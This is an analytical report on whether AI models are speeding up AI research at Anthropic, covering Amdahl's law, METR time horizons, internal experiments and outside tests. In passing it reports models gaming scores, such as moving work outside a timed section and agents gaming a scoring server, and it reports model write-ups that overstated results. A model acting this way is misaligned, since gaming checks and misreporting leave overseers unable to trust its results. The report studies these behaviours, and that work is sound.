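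Anthropic's cautious reply applies to both critics and assumes that Claude never acquires good research judgment. Anthropic argues that "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration", because people could spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that consists of setting direction, while Claude did the rest. Each person would then direct far more work. For the gains to compound, faster engineers would have to produce a better model sooner, and that model would have to make them faster again. No step in that cycle requires Claude to choose a goal, so Marcus's objection doesn't refute the argument. The cycle would also make Giansiracusa's distinction less reassuring, since a series of helpful tools could add up to a leap if each one sped up the making of the next. But the cycle weakens if much of the work stays at human speed.

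### Amdahl's law and the review queue

Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose coding is half the work of a 100-day project, and coding becomes eight times as fast. The 50 days of coding shrink to 6.25, but the other 50 days remain, so the project takes 56.25 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if Claude wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding alone can't make it more than twice as fast.

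| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 8 times faster | If it is 45 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 14 times | 20 times |

The share of research that AI speeds up matters more than how much faster that share gets. The first two rows describe the view that coding is a modest part of research, in which case further progress in coding would change little. Anthropic's "single-digit fraction" belongs in the last row, where an enormous acceleration is possible even if people always set the direction. The June paper does not report how Anthropic's researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now, which would settle which row is right. Without that information, the claim of "compounding"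 rests on an assumption about the size of the part that only humans can do.

Human review has stayed slow at Anthropic and become a bottleneck, and staff also had more ideas and prototypes than they could pursue. Review could slow a project more than Amdahl's law implies, because the law assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If review took ten of the 100 days, and the same project came to contain eight times as much code, reviewing every line with the same care would take 80 days, and the project would finish later than it did without AI. A company can avoid this by reviewing less carefully or by giving the review to Claude as well, but either choice weakens the claim that coding remains entirely under human control.

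Other software developers have the same problem. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools could write much more code than those without, but the amount of new software did not rise as much. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) likewise identifies review as the next bottleneck. Evidence of rising output also comes from outside Anthropic, in OpenAI's Codex, an open project. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core Codex contributors would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

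Kwa's analysis shows that the Amdahl's law calculation is also flawed. It treats "eight times" as the increase in coding speed, but Anthropic measured the amount of code. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, total code could have at most doubled, because the rest of the work would have limited how much code engineers could use. It rose eightfold, so engineers must now use more code for each piece of research. Much of that extra code could be useful, or it could be padding.

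Kwa thinks a good part of the new code is useful. A standard formula in economics multiplies the inputs to production together, each raised to the power of its original share of the work. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, eight times the code would produce about 2.8 times the research (the square root of eight). Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code and some of the new code is wordy or barely useful. Colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the result would fall below two if researchers were writing a lot of code for its own sake.

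Even if each researcher did 2.8 times the work, progress would speed up by less than that, because AI development also depends on computing power. Under a weighting that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the overall gain would be about 1.8 times. Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In April it said the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling and was more in engineering than in research judgment. By August, in a risk report covered by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

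### The newer figures

The code figures have risen sharply since June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Critics had already found this kind of evidence inadequate. The rise from 80% to 90% halves the share of code that people type but doesn't show who decides what to build. If coding is half the work, making it 45 times as fast instead of eight times raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 times to just under 2 times.

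The best answer to Giansiracusa came from measuring the models instead of the code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credited most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Progress did speed up, then, and "helpful" is now too weak a word for AI's contribution. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic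 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even at METR's estimate, the pace of improvement rose far less than code output, roughly doubling while code per engineer rose 45-fold.

None of that answers Marcus, since people were still directing the faster work. The securities filing connects coding to self-improvement only as an ambition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop" as the core of the company's business plan. The June paper used the same phrase for the stage it dated "20XX?", and planning for that stage does not show that it is under way.

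Anthropic's only figure on who directs the work appeared in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This is closer to what Marcus was asking for than any count of lines of code, but it has the same weaknesses as the 76% figure because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A model reading a project's records may credit Claude with choices that people made in an earlier meeting. "Led" could also describe the search for the debugging option, where Claude ran the whole investigation after someone else had picked the problem.

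If the 26% figure is accurate, people still lead about three quarters of the work. If Claude did its share instantly and nothing else changed, the overall gain would be 1.35 times by Amdahl's law. The growth since February is more striking, but its meaning depends on what kind of work Claude took over. Anthropic could separate the projects in which Claude carried out a plan from those in which it chose the question or abandoned a failing approach. If most of the increase was in choosing questions, Marcus's description of the work as "entirely under human control" would need revising.

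## Anthropic's own experiments on whether Claude can do research

Anthropic tried to test Claude's part in research directly before it published the June paper. Favaro and Clark describe three experiments, in which Claude made a piece of training code run faster, suggested a researcher's next step partway through an investigation, and ran a small research project from beginning to end. The results are more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a count of lines of code, because the experiments come closer to the decisions that people still make, although each one leaves out some of those decisions.

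### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting the running time from 60 minutes to 20 gives a score of 3. Grading is based on timing and automatic checks, which leaves less room for opinion than in the other experiments.

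Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

In a footnote, Favaro and Clark warn readers not to take the 52 literally, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If a program runs for 60 minutes and wastes 55 of them, an engineer who removes all the waste makes it 12 times as fast. If it wastes only six minutes, removing all of them makes it about 1.1 times as fast. The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast, since its engineers have presumably already removed the easy waste from their own code.

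Favaro and Clark put more weight on comparisons that use the same starting code, both between older and newer models and between Claude and a person. The comparison between models is sounder, because a person's speed-up depends heavily on how long they work and does not grow in proportion to that time. In April, Anthropic published figures for a similar test in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks released alongside it. The company equates a fourfold speed-up on that test with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40. The June paper calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, but it gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week, so the word applies only to a comparison with one working day of human effort.

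Five days after the June paper, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that a bug had affected every earlier run of the test. Different runs had used different types of processor, and the running time depends partly on the processor. Staff chose a single type and retested the models, with about 30 attempts each.

| Model | Score first published | Score on the same processor |
|---|---|---|
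| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 69.6 |

The trend survives the correction. Mythos Preview scored about 15 times as high as Opus 4 on the same processor, compared with 17 times in the published figures. (The June card lists Mythos Preview's published score as 42.4, although the April card had printed 51.9. With the lower number the ratio is 14.)

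The new scores also depend heavily on persistence. Opus 4.8 did much worse than the model it replaced, mainly because it usually judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up changes and stopped. Its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best.

Persistence can also go wrong. In one everyday job that Anthropic describes in the April card, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58 and the difference was noise. Research judgment includes knowing which results to trust, and a test with an automatic score does little to measure that. On the speed test itself, Mythos Preview found a way to get faster times by moving work outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic threw out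 invalid attempts like this and had people check the highest scores.

By September the test was no longer much use because recent models had passed the highest human baselines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company did not run this test, or others like it, on that model. The experiment is good evidence that Claude excels at a kind of work that matters in AI engineering when someone else has picked the code and decided what counts as better.

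### Choosing the next step

To find out whether Claude could make some of the choices too, Favaro and Clark examined real work sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Favaro and Clark found a moment where the researcher made a choice that sent the work off course for a while. They showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher's idea or the first model's was better.

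Over 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but it may be much smaller or larger than 13 points, because with so few moments, chance alone could shift either percentage by eight or nine points.

The selection of moments helps the model. If a rival were asked to improve on a chess player's worst moves, the rival could win most of the comparisons and still be the weaker player. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this. They use the human's choice as a baseline for comparing successive models, and do not claim that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

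In a footnote, Favaro and Clark report repeating the test on 127 moments where the human's next move had already been strong. There, the AI grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. They included this as a check on the grader, since one biased toward AI suggestions would have preferred them here too. The grader passed, but the result also suggests that a model taking over from a researcher who was on the right track would seldom improve on the researcher's next move.

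A real project contains both kinds of moment. Let *p* be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go astray, and suppose that all the others resemble the 127 strong ones. The share of moments at which the model has the better idea is then

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

The model wins 24% of the time if researchers go wrong in 10% of decisions, and 42% of the time if they go wrong in half. It wins half the time only if they go wrong in about 68% of decisions.

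Nobody knows the real *p*, and many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. But professional researchers probably don't go wrong that often, and if so, a team that always replaced its own next step with Mythos Preview's would usually make the project worse. For Opus 4.5, assuming it also won 20% of the strong moments, *p* would have to be about 0.97. Claude improved a lot in the five months between the two models but still needed to improve further.

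This calculation is unfair to Claude in one respect, because researchers don't have to follow its advice every time. If they could tell when they were about to go wrong, they could follow it only then. But recognising those moments also takes research judgment, and the experiment did not test whether Claude can do it.

A more serious problem is that the AI grader knew how each session ended. Suppose faulty data causes nine crashes out of ten. Checking the data first is then the right choice every time, but to a grader who knows that the tenth crash had another cause, that check looks like a detour and a lucky guess looks like insight. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so nobody knows where they would have led. The grader also came from the same family as the models being tested, a weakness that also affects the 76% success rate on coding tasks. Anthropic could address much of this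 by giving the same moments to experienced researchers who did not know how the sessions ended.

Even a perfect grader would have measured only part of research judgment, because a person had already decided that the crash or the poor test score was worth investigating. Favaro and Clark answer that day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions, and they call the result an "early signal". Techzine suggests that Claude's better suggestions may owe as much to a growing "not-to-do" list as to genuine self-reflection. A model that avoided more known mistakes would still run better investigations, but it would have less of an advantage on problems nobody had met before, which matter a great deal in research.

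For the April system card, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview and reports that only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it even odds of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Staff named weaknesses including taste, checking its own work and managing a vague task for a week. In the first weeks of use, people at the company claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

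### Running a project from start to finish

In the most ambitious experiment, agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Some of those answers are wrong, and the strong model has to learn the intended task without also learning the mistakes.

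Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the full account on Anthropic's alignment site in April 2026. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the student had four billion. Both were freely available models and tiny compared with Claude. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it recovered:

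share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the teacher's performance, and the ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher picks the better answer 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or a quarter of the gap. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

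Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. With the made-up figures above, the humans' student would have been right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace, but could read the others' findings on a forum and submit its attempts to a server for scoring. Most of their ideas were simple. One method, which recovered 68% of the gap, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Wen and colleagues call a few of the other ideas "alien". The agents also succeeded with many approaches that the team had expected to fail.

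Besides choosing the problem and the scoring rules, people gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction to start from, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data received. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had, which would be less than 70% of it, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers. But the agents also did worse when the team prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, so the best results came with a small amount of human direction.

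The comparison behind the figures of 23% and 97% favoured the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. If each person worked eight hours a day, together they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this let the agents practise on what was supposed to be the test. Some agents tried to game the scoring in ways the team hadn't predicted, though Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries. The human figure is therefore a low estimate of what people could do, and the agents' figure is probably somewhat inflated. The difference is still large, and each hour of an agent's work cost only $22.

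It matters more whether the methods work on other tasks, and the results were mixed. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap when the team applied it to judging mathematical answers, and 47% on computer code, still twice the human figure. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system it uses for its own products. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made the disappearance of the gains its main point. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that the result "didn't transfer cleanly", which understates Anthropic's failure to detect any improvement.

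Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method failed. In its general summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, a description The Decoder repeated. The technical report describes it as one of the top-performing ideas, and elsewhere gives its score as 78%, well below the record of 97%. So the record-setting method may never have been tested on a Claude model. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own set-up was at fault, because they made Sonnet 4 choose between two answers without letting it reason first. But they accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used. Anthropic said in its summary that it had chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because success could be measured by a single number.

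### The August follow-up

Some of the same researchers had more success four months later. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten common faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents' methods were scored on public benchmarks, and the best ones also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long run, agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

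For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid people $150 an hour. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and people.

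The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This result is harder to dismiss. In April, the agents had needed people to assign them different directions, but in this study that help made little difference. If agents can choose their own approach to a goal, experienced researchers may be less necessary than Anthropic's critics assume, at least where good benchmarks already exist, though people still had to build those benchmarks.

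Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes an early test on one of Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and carried out post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, on an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model approached the alignment scores of the released Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples. This partly addresses the failure on Sonnet 4, and of all these experiments it came closest to one Claude model building another. But the scores cover only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 had set out to fix, so the model might have been worse in other ways. Sonnet 5 also did not help decide which faults mattered.

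### Missing audits and missing credit

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* objects that every figure behind the warning came from inside the company and that nobody had independently audited them. That isn't true of every figure, since METR measured the time horizons that the June paper cites. The weak-to-strong study is also easier to check than the others, because the team released its code and data and used models that anyone can download. But the objection is fair for the next-step test, which outsiders can't repeat without Anthropic's private sessions.

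The speed test illustrates why outside checks are worth having. Its hardware bug had affected about a year of published scores by the time Anthropic reported it. The company deserves credit for disclosing the error and rerunning the test, and most of the scores went up. An outside auditor might have found the bug sooner, and would have had no stake in whether the scores rose or fell.

An audit could confirm that the results were accurate without explaining what caused them. It would then not resolve the complaint from Tom's Hardware that Anthropic did not separate AI's contribution to recent progress from other causes. Claude's score on the speed test rose from 3 to 52 because Anthropic had built better models, but that does not mean Claude built them. If people made the discoveries and bought the chips, the rapid improvement shows only that Anthropic is good at building models.

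Anthropic had partly answered this in April, with a finding that supports the critics. The company combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, which had begun to rise faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. The rate had increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts divided the earlier period from the recent one. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". By the company's own account, therefore, the model that scored 52 on the speed test and 64% on the next-step test was largely the result of human work. Favaro and Clark do not mention this in the June paper.

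Critics cannot check this evidence either. Anthropic admits that this is the part of its case it is "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details of the advance are sensitive, though it gave some of them to outside reviewers. Only earlier, weaker models were available to help build Mythos Preview, so the finding is also weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

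Mythos 5 provided the first evidence on that. If AI's contributions had started to compound, the new model should have pulled further ahead of the old trend. Instead, Anthropic reported on 9 June that it was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, and called this "inconsistent with the type of compounding acceleration" that its safety policy is meant to catch. The June paper's claim of "compounding acceleration" may still be true, because the policy targets a dramatic change, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, and a milder effect could also compound. But the paper gave no number for the effect, so readers could not have known whether it was supposed to be dramatic or mild.

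Tom's Hardware was right in June that evidence attributing Anthropic's acceleration to AI was missing. METR's October assessment has since favoured Anthropic, tentatively attributing most of the company's current acceleration to AI assistance. Anyone who repeats the complaint now has to explain what is wrong with METR's estimate.

### Human inventions and incremental work

Techzine accepts that automation helps but argues that people made the advances that mattered. Besides harnesses and long reasoning, it cites retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic invented for connecting models to other software. It also disputes Anthropic's view that flashes of insight are rare, saying they have been happening around AI all along.

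Favaro and Clark mean something bigger, on the scale of the Transformer or of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for any given input. They liken the incremental work between such advances to the perspiration in Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that AI is automating it. A field's pace would then depend mainly on how many experiments it can run and how quickly it gets results.

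The disagreement is partly about how to classify the same inventions. Letting a model reason at length could count as a flash of insight or as one more in a long series of attempts to get better answers from a model. If it was incremental, the weak-to-strong study is relevant, because the agents proposed and tested many modest ideas and some of them worked very well. The Model Context Protocol is harder to describe as incremental, because it has no obvious score to improve and somebody had to notice that developers needed a common standard. None of Anthropic's experiments gave Claude a chance to notice a need like that.

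Wen and colleagues raise the possibility that research may need variety more than taste. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas cheaply may come across the one a gifted researcher would have chosen at the start. But each training run in their study took less than two hours. Anthropic points out that promising ideas for large models need testing at scale, which takes a lot of computing power. A company that can run only a few such tests has to choose them well, which takes judgment that Claude has yet to demonstrate.

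One Anthropic employee, whom Favaro and Clark quote anonymously, described the arrangement in May much as Techzine would: "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them", about ten times faster than before. The human research behind Mythos Preview is the best example for Techzine's argument, though Techzine didn't use it. By September, Anthropic thought that the jump it produced had been a one-time event that raised the whole trend line, after which progress continued at roughly its old pace. A single advance by people had done more than the usual improvements from one model to the next. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that advance came from a new idea or a lot of patient work, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude could have made it.

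## What independent tests have found about AI doing AI research

Anthropic's critics wanted evidence from outside the company, and by December 2026 there was a good deal of it, mostly from METR and Epoch AI. Outside testers have found that progress on tasks with answers a computer can check is at least as fast as the June paper described, but models have mostly done badly on AI research that people have to judge.

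### How METR measures a time horizon

The June paper relied on METR for its claim that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores give little idea of what a model can do in practice. They found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and saw signs that the pace was increasing.

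According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, which can be written as

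P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do it several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares them to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the code might need much less than 12 hours.

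Outsiders have reanalysed METR's data, and the trend has proved more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 28. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

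Fithian (2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found a different problem. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of the Claude models in the June paper rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years, which is about seven and a half doublings. Nearly three of those doublings were in the easier range, so the finding makes the early gains less impressive but doesn't explain the later ones.

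In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged set of tasks included relatively few that the latest models could not do. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour figure in the June paper was close to that limit.

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, longer and harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at a four-month doubling time. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. There was no sign, on this kind of work, of the stall that Favaro and Clark had listed as one possible future.

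### What a 50% success rate shows

Whether a 50% success threshold is too low depends largely on whether anyone can tell the agent's failures from its successes. If a computer can check the answer, a company can run the agent repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time.

Real failures are less random than that. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied between attempts, so repeated attempts would have solved about two thirds of the tasks at most, however much the company spent.

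A 50% success rate is far less useful when the answer is hard to check. Suppose a research project has ten stages, each of which succeeds half the time, and an unnoticed failure at any stage ruins the result. The project would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, or about once in nine if each stage succeeded 80% of the time. People avoid this by noticing that something looks wrong and going back. That skill is part of research judgment, and it is hard to test with self-contained tasks.

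METR acknowledges that its standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when people judged their whole output instead of running automatic tests, since a program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to any maintainer.

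In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did.

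Naam's ratios depend on converting scores from Epoch AI's benchmark index into time horizons, which can introduce errors, so they should not be read as corrections to METR's measurements. The companies may also count success differently. Still, METR's own warnings give reason to expect a large gap in this direction. A 27-hour horizon does not guarantee that a model can do three days of a researcher's ordinary work.

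### Research without an answer key

In the most relevant tests for recursive self-improvement, a model tries to discover something about AI that the testers themselves would value. These tests are expensive, and there are few of them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method had produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

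Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, which is arguably worse news for automated research than the low scores. A laboratory can tolerate many failed ideas if they are reported honestly, but if an agent reports a failure as a success, somebody has to repeat the work to discover the error. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. These newer models already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models had become more inventive.

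Epoch AI's result contrasts with Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which agents far outperformed people. Both tasks produced a numerical score, so the lack of an answer key cannot fully explain the difference. Anthropic's agents succeeded with simple ideas, but the human method in Epoch AI's test may have required a less obvious one. Models seem to do best when they can easily try many variations, and a good score on one such problem is a poor predictor of the score on another.

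In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, so the models could not have read them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a problem may be hard to please, but they are also best placed to notice when a technically complete study has missed the point.

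METR (2026) found something similar five days after the June paper. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some of the tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

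The November update also included tasks of this kind. METR, which designs tests of AI, asked models to design new ones, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is particularly relevant to self-improvement, because anyone designing a better model has to decide what "better" means and how to measure it.

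Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work at about the same time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. People graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but on this work Fable averaged 82% of the standard and Astra 65%.

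The models showed familiar faults in Hong's research tasks, reusing existing ideas, settling for their first attempts and struggling to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That casts some doubt on Anthropic's use of a Claude model as the grader in its test of research judgment, although that grader passed Anthropic's check for bias. Some of Epoch AI's results were more encouraging. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, and an average of 82% is close enough that a better model might soon pass.

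### How to weigh the two kinds of result

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than models improve, and that this will determine how soon the effects are felt. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's move towards more creative tests was welcome and the weak results unsurprising.

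The way models are trained gives good reason to expect such a wide gap. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. That works well for code and mathematics because a program can score the results. Nobody has a program that can score the choice of a research direction, and it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. If this is the cause of the gap, progress on METR's standard tasks is a poor basis for predicting when models will acquire research judgment, however reliable the trend is.

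But the gap can widen while models improve at both kinds of task, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A result of zero useful tests in a batch also gives little indication of how close the models were to producing one, and a single success next year would look like a sudden leap. The weak research results are evidence that models had not yet acquired research judgment, but they come from too few tasks to show much about how long that might take.

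METR's time horizons come from hundreds of tasks and dozens of models, and outsiders have rechecked the calculations. The studies of original research cover only a handful of problems and rely on experts whose standards may vary, but they measure something much closer to what Favaro and Clark were predicting. Kirgis and colleagues' two questions would be weak evidence on their own, but five tests by three groups all found problems with the models' judgment, and no outside test has yet found a model that could reliably do without human judgment.

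Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from these mixed results. *When AI Builds AI*, written by Toner, Beers and colleagues after a workshop on the subject, reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools. The disagreement would matter less if AI could dramatically speed up its own development before it acquired good judgment, a possibility METR's reviewers raised when they examined one of Anthropic's safety documents.

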